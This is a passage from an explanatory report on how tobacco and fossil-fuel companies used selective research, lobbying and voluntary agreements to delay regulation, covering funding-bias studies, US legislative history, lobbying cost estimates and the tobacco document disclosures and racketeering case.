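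Policymakers still tended towards the truth, because results favouring B were stronger on average, but they took much longer to reach it. In the worked example, a balanced pair of studies gives policymakers about one surplus success per round, compared with four from two studies chosen at random. Balanced reporting never did better than random or full reporting in the settings tested.

The coverage of a 1986 British study did more damage than that. *Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) describes how The Times reported it under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger". The newspaper said the study involved over 12,000 people, but the study's estimate for non-smokers married to smokers rested on only 47 patients with lung cancer. It put these non-smokers' risk at 1.1 times the usual level, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 2.4, so the study could neither demonstrate an effect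 nor rule out a substantial one. Within three days the Tobacco Advisory Council, which the industry funded, was using the article.

According to *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (Peto and Doll, 1986), the researchers who did the study had also pooled all the published studies and estimated an extra risk of about 30%. One of the researchers, P. N. Lee, objected that his critics had made it seem as if he relied on a single study. He wrote in *Passive smoking* (Lee, 1986) that he had drawn on all the available evidence when he concluded that any effect was at most small. Peto and Doll answered that they had been criticising the press coverage and the industry's use of it.

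A policymaker in the simulation would have given this study almost no weight, because Bayes' rule accounts for how little evidence 47 patients provide. The Times presented the weak result as evidence of safety. Real propagandists can therefore be more effective than simulated ones, since people often mistake a failure to find an effect for proof that there is none.

### Does funding predict findings?

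If companies select research, industry-funded studies should favour the industry more often than other studies do. In 1998 Bero and Barnes analysed 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. The odds that a review concluded that second-hand smoke was harmless were 88 times higher if its author had ties to the tobacco industry. The confidence interval ran from 16 to 477, so the estimate is imprecise, but even the low end is a strong association.

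The reviews' conclusions were not associated with their quality or with whether they were peer reviewed. This fits the idea that a company can get favourable literature without using bad methods. But the estimate for quality was so imprecise that the analysis could have missed a considerable effect.

Research on e-cigarettes has produced a similar figure. *A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* (2019) reports that the odds of finding no harm were 91.5 times higher for papers with a strong or moderate conflict of interest, with a margin of error from 10.9 to 771. The assessors did this part of the work blind. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* shows that, among the 94 publications compared, 95.1% of the studies without a financial conflict found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry.

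Drug companies' research shows a much smaller difference. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The two groups were alike on most standard checks for bias, and the industry's studies were better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who received which treatment, so checking each study's methods would not have revealed the bias. Part of the problem was that conclusions matched results less often in the industry's studies.

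Newer trials show much the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results for 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

None of these comparisons can show whether a company hid unfavourable results, chose researchers who already agreed with it, or influenced how they wrote their conclusions. The evidence on heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it, suggests that some companies still withhold results. *Impact of heated tobacco products on biomarkers of potential harm* (Braznell, Dance and colleagues, 2025) found 40 trials, 29 of them with industry ties, and noted selective reporting, particularly among the industry's trials. None of the ten independent trials exposed people to the product for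 much longer than 90 minutes, while eight of the nine trials that lasted more than five days were the industry's. A regulator who wants to know about longer use must therefore rely almost entirely on industry trials, and simulated policymakers did worst in that situation.

Industry funding does not always change a review's conclusions. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review of whether e-cigarettes help people to stop smoking, reached the same conclusions after excluding studies funded by the tobacco or vaping industry, because it included enough independent research to support them.

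The tobacco industry accused its critics of relying on selected evidence, claiming that reviews of second-hand smoke were unreliable because journals preferred studies that found an effect. Bero calls this argument invalid, since about 20% of the published peer-reviewed articles reported no statistically significant effect. But she also reports that these studies took about two years longer to appear. The industry was therefore partly right, because a review written at any given time would have missed some recent studies that found no significant effect.

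### Reputation, disclosure and motive

Policymakers in the simulation never learn that the propagandist shows them only one side. If they knew, they could use the number of studies they are shown as evidence. In the example with ten studies of ten trials, they should expect to see about six studies unfavourable to B if B is worse than A, and fewer than two if it is better. If the propagandist can produce only two, B is probably better. This reasoning requires knowing how many studies exist, which Philip Morris concealed when it left INBIFO's results unpublished.

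Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might identify a biased source by comparing its results with everyone else's, or might discount the evidence it sends. They warn that some seemingly reasonable rules for distrusting sources can leave groups permanently divided.

Policymakers also need to know who funded a study before they can discount it, and tobacco companies often hid their part in research. Bero and her colleagues found that only 22% of articles from conferences on second-hand smoke named their source of funding, compared with 60% of journal articles. The industry then cited the conference papers as though they were peer-reviewed. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, complained that Lee's 1992 book on the subject did not mention that he was a consultant to the tobacco industry.

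The simulated policymakers also want only to know the truth, whereas a real minister may accept that smoking kills and still worry about tax revenue, voters who smoke, or party donors. Weatherall and colleagues left out such motives to isolate the effect of selected evidence. They acknowledge that a simulation cannot establish what happened with tobacco, but say that, combined with the historical record, it gives strong reasons to believe that the industry's methods were an important cause of the long delay in regulation. The simulation supports the more modest claim that selected evidence could have misled policymakers who were trying to get the answer right. It cannot show how many were misled, or how many already knew the answer and had other reasons to wait.

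## How far doubt and lobbying delayed laws

The United States passed its first law on cigarette labels eighteen months after the Surgeon General's report of January 1964. A ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took six years, and federal authority over tobacco products took forty-five. Congress has never capped the country's greenhouse gas emissions. It is easy to measure these gaps but harder to establish what would have happened without the doubt campaigns and the lobbying.

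### American tobacco laws from 1964 to 2009

The effect of the companies' lobbying is clearest where they stopped a stronger rule that was ready. On 23 June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, issued a rule requiring a health warning on every cigarette packet and in every cigarette advertisement. One example of the wording, given by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, called smoking dangerous and said it "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, packets would have carried the warning from January 1965 and advertisements from July.

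A House committee asked the FTC to hold off while Congress studied the subject, and the FTC agreed, according to Klebe's 1979 history for the Congressional Research Service, *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*. The industry wanted Congress to regulate it because it expected lawmakers to protect its interests, according to the historian Sarah Milov, quoted by Friedman on the History Channel's website. The companies lobbied hard and handed out a brochure, "Tobacco—a vital U.S. Industry", that stressed their contribution to federal revenue.

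President Johnson signed the labelling law on 27 July 1965. It required packets to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", with no mention of cancer or death. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* attributes the milder wording to the industry's political pressure. Congress also barred the FTC for four years from requiring warnings in advertisements. The House had wanted to bar it permanently. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, had told the Senate that warnings in advertisements would inform the public more fully than labels alone.

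In later laws, Congress again gave health campaigners part of what they wanted and the companies something in return. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) is the main critique of these bargains and the source for most of the third column below.

| Year | What Congress enacted | What it left out or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | A caution on packets, from 1966 | Any mention of cancer or death; warnings in advertisements; the power of states and cities to require their own |
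| 1970 | A ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio | The free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been obliged to carry |
| 1984 | Four rotating warnings, one of which named lung cancer | Any mention of addiction |
| 2009 | Authority over tobacco for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); large picture warnings; state power to restrict advertising | Power to ban cigarettes, remove all nicotine or require a prescription; a ban on menthol, though the FDA may add one |

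The 1970 bargain is the hardest to judge. In June 1967 the Federal Communications Commission had applied its rule on balanced coverage to cigarette advertisements, so stations that ran them also had to run a significant number of anti-smoking messages. Glantz and colleagues say that these messages influenced people more than the advertisements did, and that the industry wanted them gone. Once the advertisements left the air, stations no longer had to carry the messages. The companies moved their marketing elsewhere, and *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China* reports that they spent $14.15 billion on advertising and promotion in the United States in 2004. But smoking continued to fall after 1970, and nobody can say how much faster it would have fallen if the advertisements and the anti-smoking messages had both stayed on the air.

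By 1981 the FTC considered the existing cigarette warning outdated, abstract and overexposed, according to *Young Adults’ Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels*. Health groups and the cigarette industry then negotiated the four warnings of 1984. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* notes that without a compromise, tobacco's supporters could have blocked the bill. By January 1986, 26 states had required warnings on snuff and chewing tobacco, and many of these warnings mentioned addiction. The makers therefore negotiated for a single federal warning that would override the state ones.

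The FDA claimed authority over tobacco in 1996 and issued rules against marketing it to young people. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that authority. The 2009 law put the 1996 rules into effect. These thirteen years are the easiest part of the forty-five-year wait to trace to the companies, though they won this delay with a legal argument that did not rely on doubt about the science.

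The companies also went to court over the picture warnings. According to *Call to Action*, one federal appeals court accepted the idea of factual picture warnings, while another struck down the FDA's designs because the agency lacked substantial evidence that they would reduce smoking. In March 2013 the FDA gave up its appeal and said it would design new warnings. According to *Public attitudes toward larger cigarette pack warnings*, the warnings introduced in 1985 were still on packets more than thirty years later.

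### What a year's delay costs

Congress's first label reached packets about a year later than the FTC's would have, assuming no court had delayed the FTC. The harm from that delay depends on how well the label worked. *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns* cites a 1967 FTC report, which concluded from a survey of health professionals and consumers that the label had not reduced smoking. Cigarette sales rose in the label's first two months. People in the survey thought the wording was too vague, and the FTC recommended naming diseases such as cancer. The year's delay therefore probably caused few deaths, while the loss of the stronger wording for two decades may have caused many more. But the respondents were giving opinions about what would work, and nobody had tested the stronger label on smokers.

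The deaths caused by delaying a tobacco law can be estimated from cigarette sales. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* compares sales with deaths from smoking twenty years later and finds one death for every 1.0 to 1.2 million cigarettes sold in the United States and Canada. Americans bought about 32.6 trillion cigarettes between 1960 and 2020, an average of roughly 540 billion a year. If a law would have cut sales by 1%, each year's delay meant about 5.4 billion extra cigarettes and eventually 4,500 to 5,400 deaths. If it would have cut sales by 5%, each year's delay meant 22,500 to 27,000 deaths.

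These figures are rough because the risk per cigarette varies between smokers. People who start young and never stop run by far the greatest risk, and those who stop before the age of 40 avoid more than 90% of it. A law that kept teenagers from starting would therefore save more lives per cigarette avoided than one that persuaded older smokers to cut down. The calculation also doesn't show how much of any delay the companies caused.

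The same review describes a Canadian case in which the companies' part is clearer. In the 1990s, tobacco companies smuggled their own cigarettes into Canada to force the government to lower the tobacco tax. Canadians smoked 30 to 40 billion more cigarettes over a decade because of the smuggling and the lower legal prices that followed. The review's author expects the extra smoking to kill 30,000 to 40,000 people.

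### Other reasons for slow tobacco laws

Nicotine would have made tobacco hard to regulate even if every manufacturer had been candid. A government that banned cigarettes would have faced tens of millions of addicted voters and a large illegal market. The 2009 US tobacco law requires the government to consider whether a new product rule would create significant demand for contraband. Smoking also takes decades to kill, which made the danger easy to underestimate.

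But addiction's effect on the laws depended partly on what the companies did. Brown & Williamson had kept its nicotine research from the Surgeon General's committee, so legislators in 1965 were working from a report that called smoking a habit. Addiction also does little to explain the delay in warnings and advertising rules, since these leave smokers free to buy cigarettes.

Money from tobacco gave politicians another reason to wait. In Britain, tobacco was a major source of tax revenue. In the United States, the federal government also supported the price of the crop. In March 1964 Senator John Williams of Delaware asked why the government should spend $40 million a year subsidising a crop that the Surgeon General had strongly criticised. He proposed repealing the programme, but Congress kept it. Klebe adds that members from tobacco-growing states were the main sponsors of hearings at which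 witnesses disputed the Surgeon General's findings. As late as September 1978, a House subcommittee on tobacco heard testimony that other people's smoke did not endanger non-smokers.

These members would have defended their growers without prompting from cigarette companies. But growers and cigarette companies also worked together. Growers' associations had helped sponsor the Frank Statement, and the industry made the farm and revenue arguments for them in its brochure. A senator from a tobacco state who repeated the industry's doubts may have believed them, found them useful, or both.

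Other countries' experience suggests that neither addiction nor revenue made delay inevitable. According to Klebe, Italy moved to forbid tobacco advertising before the Surgeon General decided to set up his committee in 1962. Britain took cigarette advertisements off television five years before the United States banned them from broadcasting. American campaigners also won their fight for smoke-free flights outright. Congress banned smoking on flights of up to two hours in 1988, on flights of up to six hours in 1989, and on all flights to and from the country in 2000. Glantz and colleagues say the industry opposed these laws vehemently, and they credit the victory to health groups that stayed united. It also helped that flight attendants and nonsmoking passengers could not escape the smoke.

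### Climate law from Kyoto to cap and trade

In July 1997, before governments met at Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries over the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

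The campaign to spread doubt about climate science can explain only part of this vote. Senators who accepted the science also voted for the resolution, and the resolution's objections concerned fairness and cost. A group working with API drafted its plan to publicise scientific uncertainty in 1998, after the vote. But oil companies had also campaigned on cost. Mobil's 1997 advertorials warned of economic turmoil as well as stressing scientific uncertainty, so the economic objection was partly the industry's own message.

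Congress came closest to limiting emissions with the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as the Waxman–Markey bill. It would have capped national emissions at 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050, and let companies trade permits to emit, an arrangement called cap and trade. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. By the summer of 2010 its supporters in the Senate were still a handful of votes short, and they gave up.

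Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, estimated that companies and campaign groups spent more than $2 billion (in 2016 prices) lobbying Congress over climate change from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. He searched official lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", found 64,162 matching reports, and used them to estimate the share of each sector's lobbying budget that went to climate change. The total leaves out advertising, think tanks and public relations. The table shows his figures for each two-year Congress.

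| Congress | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 64 | $58.1 million |
| 2003–04 | 80 | $57.7 million |
| 2005–06 | 100 | $92.5 million |
| 2007–08 | 124 | $442.8 million |
| 2009–10 | 248 | $715.5 million |
| 2011–12 | 114 | $315.3 million |
| 2013–14 | 234 | $228.9 million |
| 2015–16 | 92 | $153.8 million |

Companies spent most on lobbying when a law looked likely. Members of Congress introduced nearly as many climate bills in 2013–14 as in 2009–10, but in the later period Republicans held the House and President Obama would have vetoed bills that hindered climate action, so neither side's bills could become law. Spending fell to less than a third of its peak.

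Brulle also found that business associations and the transport, electricity and fossil fuel sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. He warns that these sectors were divided, so the ratio does not compare spending against climate laws with spending in favour of them. Electricity companies that relied on natural gas tended to lobby for the Waxman–Markey bill, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it.

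He did not try to measure what the money achieved, and he notes that the bill passed the House despite the imbalance. He also reviews a study of 98 policy issues between 1999 and 2002, in which Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more resources had no consistent advantage, while the side defending existing policy had a very large one. But policymakers interviewed for a 2017 study by Christian Downie thought lobbying was a major reason for the bill's defeat.

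### Measuring the effect of lobbying on one bill

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) made what they believe was the first attempt to quantify that effect. They had to work out which companies would have gained or lost from the bill without relying on the companies' own statements. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, by Meng, and *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, by Gabbatiss (2019), explain the method.

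While Congress was considering the bill, people could bet on whether it would pass, and the price of a bet showed how likely bettors thought that was. Meng and Rode measured how each company's share price moved when those odds changed. If a ten-percentage-point rise in the odds made a company's shares fall by 0.3%, for example, that would imply investors expected the law to reduce the company's value by about 3%. Companies that stood to gain or lose more, by this measure, also spent more on lobbying.

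Meng and Rode then fitted a model in which companies on both sides lobby to change the odds, with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, even though the expected winners spent more. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Earlier research had put the worldwide cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop corresponds to an expected cost of about $60 billion.

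In the model, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. News reports often call this a 13% cut, but it is a fall of 13 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the original chance. The $60 billion is an expected cost, just as a 10% risk of losing $100 has an expected cost of $10. Even if the model is exactly right, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying. Lobbying raised that chance to 58%, so it accounts for 13 of the 58 points, or a little over a fifth of the risk of failure.

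The estimate also covers only companies listed on the stock market, which did about 86% of the lobbying on the bill, McMahon notes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. The economists also can't be sure how other events affected the outcome. Senator Edward Kennedy's death in August 2009 left the Democrats without the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster. President Obama put health care first, the Tea Party movement grew, and BP's oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. McMahon adds that the economists did not mention the aftermath of the 2008 recession.

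Nor can they say why the losers lobbied more effectively, though they suggest the losers may have been better organised or better informed, or had more influence through other issues. Baumgartner's finding offers a simpler explanation, that blocking a bill is easier than passing one. If so, part of the 13 points comes from the Senate's rules, which would have helped the opponents of almost any large bill.

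The study also cannot show how much doubt contributed, because it measures spending on lobbyists regardless of what they said. The biggest spenders among the expected losers were FedEx ($35.8 million) and Boeing ($27.7 million), neither of which had run a campaign against climate science like ExxonMobil's. Chevron was among the expected winners. The result is the best available estimate of how company lobbying affected one American climate bill, but it gives little indication of how far decades of denial had already weakened public support.

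### Other reasons for slow climate policy

Modern economies depend on cheap energy, and replacing it is expensive whatever anyone believes about the science. In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, Meng used the same betting market to estimate that the Waxman–Markey bill would have cut the value of listed American companies by $150 billion, with the largest losses in industries that emit the most carbon. A coal-burning utility could oppose the bill without doubting global warming. Legislators whose constituents drove long distances or worked in coal mines also had reasons to oppose it.

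Companies' losses depended partly on how Congress wrote the bill. Industries that would have received free permits did better in Meng's estimates. Meng and Rode calculated that giving more free permits to selected opponents could have raised the bill's chances of passing, though they acknowledged this might be unpopular.

Economists also blame free-riding for weak climate policy, and UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* calls this a common explanation. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each government is tempted to let others act. The $467 billion cost of the bill's failure is a worldwide figure, so Americans would have received only part of the benefit if it had passed. The Byrd–Hagel resolution was in effect a complaint about free-riding by developing countries. But free-riding cannot be the general reason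 governments act slowly on harmful products, because tobacco laws were slow too, even though a country that reduces smoking keeps nearly all of the benefit.

Governments also moved slowly where organised denial was weaker than in the United States. The Kyoto Protocol set industrial countries an average emissions target only about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–12, and most of the governments that agreed to it accepted the IPCC's findings. This is probably the best evidence that denial was not the main cause of delay worldwide, but it is weaker if other governments' decisions depended on the United States. Meng argues that they did, because negotiators based the Paris Agreement of 2015 on voluntary national pledges partly so that the United States could join without a climate law. If lobbying helped to defeat the Waxman–Markey bill, it may also have weakened the commitments of countries where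 the lobbyists did not work.

### Companies that accept the harm

A company that has stopped disputing the science can still delay a law by offering a weaker substitute or helping to write the rules.

British governments relied on voluntary agreements with cigarette makers for about thirty years after the Royal College of Physicians' 1962 report. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes a 1972 agreement under which packets carried "health hints", such as advice to leave a long stub. Warnings became compulsory only in 1991 and covered just 6% of the packet. Britain introduced them to follow a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed.

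A strategic planning document written for a major British tobacco company in 1989 helps to explain why the industry liked voluntary agreements. According to Gilmore and colleagues, it shows that the companies knew these agreements were ineffective and promoted them to head off binding rules and to gain credibility with governments and access to them. One company's document is not conclusive evidence about every manufacturer, but researchers did find that children still saw a great deal of tobacco marketing after the industry had agreed to restrict it. Ministers bear some of the responsibility, since the agreements also spared them a fight over legislation.

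The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the United States. In August 1970 the FTC proposed requiring cigarette advertisements to state tar and nicotine content. The companies offered to do so voluntarily, and the FTC suspended the rule. In 1992, Lebanese officials began discussing a warning that would have named cancer and heart disease and covered 20% of the packet. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a document that describes informal talks between industry and government as aiming "to slow down the possible introduction of further legislation". The 1995 law required a more general warning, which only had to be visible to the naked eye.

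Philip Morris went further and publicly supported regulation. The 2009 law grew out of a failed settlement that tobacco companies had negotiated in 1997. Philip Morris endorsed the bill, which did not need its rivals' support to pass. Glantz and colleagues found several business reasons for this endorsement in the company's documents. Philip Morris sold the most cigarettes in the United States, so rules that made it harder to launch new products would help protect its position. Its 1998 legal paper on "reasonable" regulation proposed that the government take over informing adults about the inherent risks of smoking, while adults continued to accept those risks. Glantz and colleagues think the company expected this to reduce its liability in court, as the 1965 label had done. Since 1996 it had also been running Project Sunrise, an eleven-year plan to restore its reputation.

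Philip Morris was also preparing to influence the science behind the rules. In 1999 the FDA commissioned the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, to report on how to assess less harmful tobacco products. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) describe what followed in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, drawing on about 1,000 industry documents. Philip Morris hired a lobbying firm to find ways into the process, and the company's lawyers compiled reports on every member of the Institute's committee. Industry executives were pleased with the final report, but Tan and colleagues accept that the Institute might have reached the same conclusions anyway.

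Critics of the 2009 law feared regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The law put three non-voting representatives of tobacco manufacturers and growers on the FDA's twelve-member scientific advisory committee. The National Cancer Institute had already let industry representatives join its Tobacco Working Group in 1968, and Judge Kessler later found that the companies used their places to monitor the government's work and obstruct animal tests of cigarettes.

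The law's supporters could reply that an imperfect law was better than none. They had negotiated its terms when Republicans seemed likely to control Congress for years, and many health organisations backed it. Glantz and colleagues argue that the 2008 election had made a stronger bill possible. Nobody knows whether Congress would have passed a bill that Philip Morris opposed.

Several energy companies took a similar approach to cap and trade. Brulle cites work by the political scientist Jacob Grumbach, who found companies that belonged both to a coalition supporting climate legislation and to a coal industry group opposing it. Grumbach regards their support as a hedge by companies that preferred no law but wanted a say in any that passed. They stopped lobbying for a law once the threat of one was over.

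In January 2009, as the new Congress prepared to take up cap and trade, ExxonMobil's Rex Tillerson said that he would prefer a carbon tax, a policy many economists also prefer. In 2021 Greenpeace's investigative unit, Unearthed, secretly recorded Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington, who thought he was talking to a recruiter. McCoy said that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. Darren Woods, the chief executive, said McCoy's remarks did not represent the company's position. McCoy may have been trying to impress a possible employer, and one lobbyist's opinion does not prove what the company's directors wanted. But his forecast was sound, and a company takes little risk by supporting a tax that it does not expect Congress to pass.

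## How the internal documents came out and what courts found

Most of the tobacco industry's private papers became public through a former employee of a law firm and, a few years later, through a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota. Journalists made Exxon's public in 2015. The tobacco papers led to a federal judgment that the companies had committed fraud, while most of the courts hearing climate suits have so far ruled only on whether the suits can go ahead.

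### The box from "Mr Butts"

In 1988 the law firm Wyatt, Tarrant and Coombs, which represented Brown & Williamson, hired Merrell Williams as a paralegal. He read internal documents from the company and BAT and picked out any that might hurt the company in court. The firm laid him off in 1992, but he kept copies of thousands of pages. In 1993 Williams, who had smoked heavily, learned that he had a serious heart ailment. He offered to return the documents, but he blamed his illness on the stress of reading them and threatened to sue unless the firm settled. The firm sued him for theft.

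On 12 May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received an unsolicited box from a sender who called himself "Mr Butts". According to Cummings and Pollay's *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, it contained the papers Williams had copied. Glantz and his colleagues described the papers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995 and then in a book, *The Cigarette Papers*. President Clinton later said these accounts had influenced his decision to propose regulating nicotine as a drug, the policy the Supreme Court blocked in 2000.

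The first of the 1995 articles, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, argued that the companies could not have believed their own denials. Lawyers had steered scientists away from certain research, and a company that doubted the link between smoking and disease would have had no reason to fear the results. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because study results vary by chance and even a sincere sceptic might worry that one bad result would reach a jury. The argument is stronger for nicotine, which Brown & Williamson's general counsel had already called addictive.

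The box was also a biased sample, since Williams's job had been to find the most damaging papers.

### The archives

Minnesota's lawsuit largely solved that problem. The state had sued over the cost of treating illnesses caused by smoking, and under the settlement the companies released about 33 million pages. At first, researchers had to read them on paper in a Minneapolis warehouse. Under the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the major companies also put the documents on their websites. In 2001 a $15 million grant paid for a permanent electronic archive at Glantz's university.

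Even this archive is incomplete. Judge Kessler later found that the companies had suppressed documents and research to hide the truth from the public and limit their liability.

Some important papers came out in other ways. John Hill, whose firm designed the industry's campaign of doubt, gave his papers to the Wisconsin State Historical Society shortly after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, and the archive kept them sealed until 1989. They included a confidential memo from mid-1954 about the public relations work. Cummings and Pollay speculate that Hill had moral qualms and wanted the memo to come out.

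No lawsuit has made the oil companies' internal documents public on a similar scale. Historians of tobacco can search millions of pages, whereas Supran and colleagues had 32 documents from Exxon and ExxonMobil.

The table shows roughly how long some of the best-known papers stayed private.

| Document | Written | Made public | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teague's survey of cancer research, Reynolds | 1953 | By 1998 | Up to 45 |
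| Memo in John Hill's papers | 1954 | 1989 | 35 |
| Wakeham's memo on carcinogens, Philip Morris | 1961 | 1988 | 27 |
| Yeaman's memo on nicotine, Brown & Williamson | 1963 | 1994 | 31 |
| Black's paper on the greenhouse effect, Exxon | 1978 | 2015 | 37 |

The first large disclosure of tobacco companies' internal documents came in 1994, 41 years after the earliest company document (1953). For Exxon the gap was 37 years, from 1978 to 2015. The oil industry's gap would be about 70 years if counted from Epstein's 1954 funding request, which DeSmog publicised in 2024, but that request came from outside the industry. The tobacco and Exxon gaps are not directly comparable, because the tobacco companies publicly denied what their papers contained for most of the 41 years, while Exxon's scientists published much of their research and the company's advice to its managers stayed private for 37 years.

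### The racketeering case

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). The case was a civil one, so nobody faced prison. Judge Kessler heard it without a jury, in a trial that began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. The appeal ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), sets out what the government had to prove:

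1. The defendants belonged to an enterprise, meaning a group with a common purpose, some organisation and continuity over time.
2. Each defendant took part in its affairs through a pattern of racketeering, which requires at least two acts.
3. The acts, in this case mail and wire fraud, furthered a scheme to defraud. A letter could count even if nothing in it was false.
4. The defendants intended to defraud, and their false statements concerned something that would matter to a reasonable buyer.

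The government did not have to show that anyone had bought cigarettes because of the statements, so it could win without settling how much difference the industry's denials had made.

The government alleged 148 racketeering acts, and the companies' admissions established 79 of them. Some of the acts were letters about paying for "special projects", research that the Council for Tobacco Research funded to support the industry's case.

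To prove that there was a RICO enterprise, the government relied largely on the agreement that followed the 1953 Plaza Hotel meeting. According to a planning memo, no company would claim that its brand was "less likely to cause you-know-what". The companies argued that RICO covered groups of individuals but not groups that included corporations. The appeals court rejected this argument, as had every other federal appeals court to consider it.

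Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking and second-hand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they controlled nicotine levels to sustain addiction, and that they marketed to young people. They had also misrepresented light cigarettes as less harmful and suppressed research. She wrote that the companies had known many of these facts for at least fifty years (quoted by Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids). She also criticized the industry's lawyers, who she said had played "an absolutely central role" in the enterprise (CNNMoney, 2006).

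The appeals court gave examples of the gap between public statements and internal knowledge.

| Subject | In public | Inside the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Reynolds called the link with smoking "an open controversy" | Reynolds scientists had written 28 years earlier that the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes was well established |
| Nicotine | A Tobacco Institute vice president compared smokers to chocoholics | A 1991 Reynolds report said "we are basically in the nicotine business" |
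| Light cigarettes | Companies promoted them as less harmful | A 1978 BAT memo said most habitual smokers made up for the lower nicotine, and so took in more tar |
| Second-hand smoke | A Tobacco Institute booklet said nobody had shown it was a hazard | Companies feared that their own research would produce unfavourable results |

The evidence on light cigarettes was especially damaging because the companies had for some time understood the problem better than health officials did. Smokers of low-tar brands took deeper or more frequent puffs, or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, to get the nicotine they needed. Cummings and Pollay point out that health authorities had themselves encouraged smokers to switch to filtered and low-tar cigarettes in the 1950s and 1960s. But the companies kept selling these cigarettes after they knew that switching didn't work.

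Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous cigarettes off the market. She also issued no orders against Liggett, which had left the conspiracy by admitting that smoking was addictive and caused cancer and by helping the government's case.

### Whose knowledge counts

A false statement is not fraud if the speaker sincerely believes it. The internal documents mattered in court because they could show that executives knew their company's denials were false, whereas the Surgeon General's reports could show only that the denials were false.

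The companies argued that Kessler had added together what different employees knew and treated the total as the company's intent. The appeals court also doubted that this would be lawful. It said that a court has to look at the state of mind of the particular officers who made, ordered or approved a statement. But people rarely write down that they are lying, so a judge may infer it from the circumstances. The appeals court described a sequence that would support the inference:

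- Company research points repeatedly to a conclusion, such as that smoking is addictive.
- Internal memos repeatedly accept that conclusion, whether or not each one reached the chief executive.
- The chief executive or another senior official then publicly says the opposite.

It also held that reckless disregard for the truth was enough. A chemist's private note would not have met this test without evidence about the executives who spoke in public.

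Some direct evidence concerned individuals. Joseph Cullman, Philip Morris's president, said on television in 1971 that cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their babies, though Wakeham had given him contrary information two years earlier. William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, warned its president that their basic position might lead to a finding that they were making false or misleading statements to sell cigarettes. William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that executives there discussed how to respond to the evidence on disease but never disputed it.

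Reynolds nevertheless asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in its petition (RJR, 2010) that nobody had alleged that any individual connected with the companies had said something they believed to be false. This was fair to the extent that Kessler had relied mainly on circumstantial evidence. But the appeals court had already upheld her conclusion that senior officials made or approved statements they knew to be false or misleading. In June 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side.

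### Why the remedies were narrow

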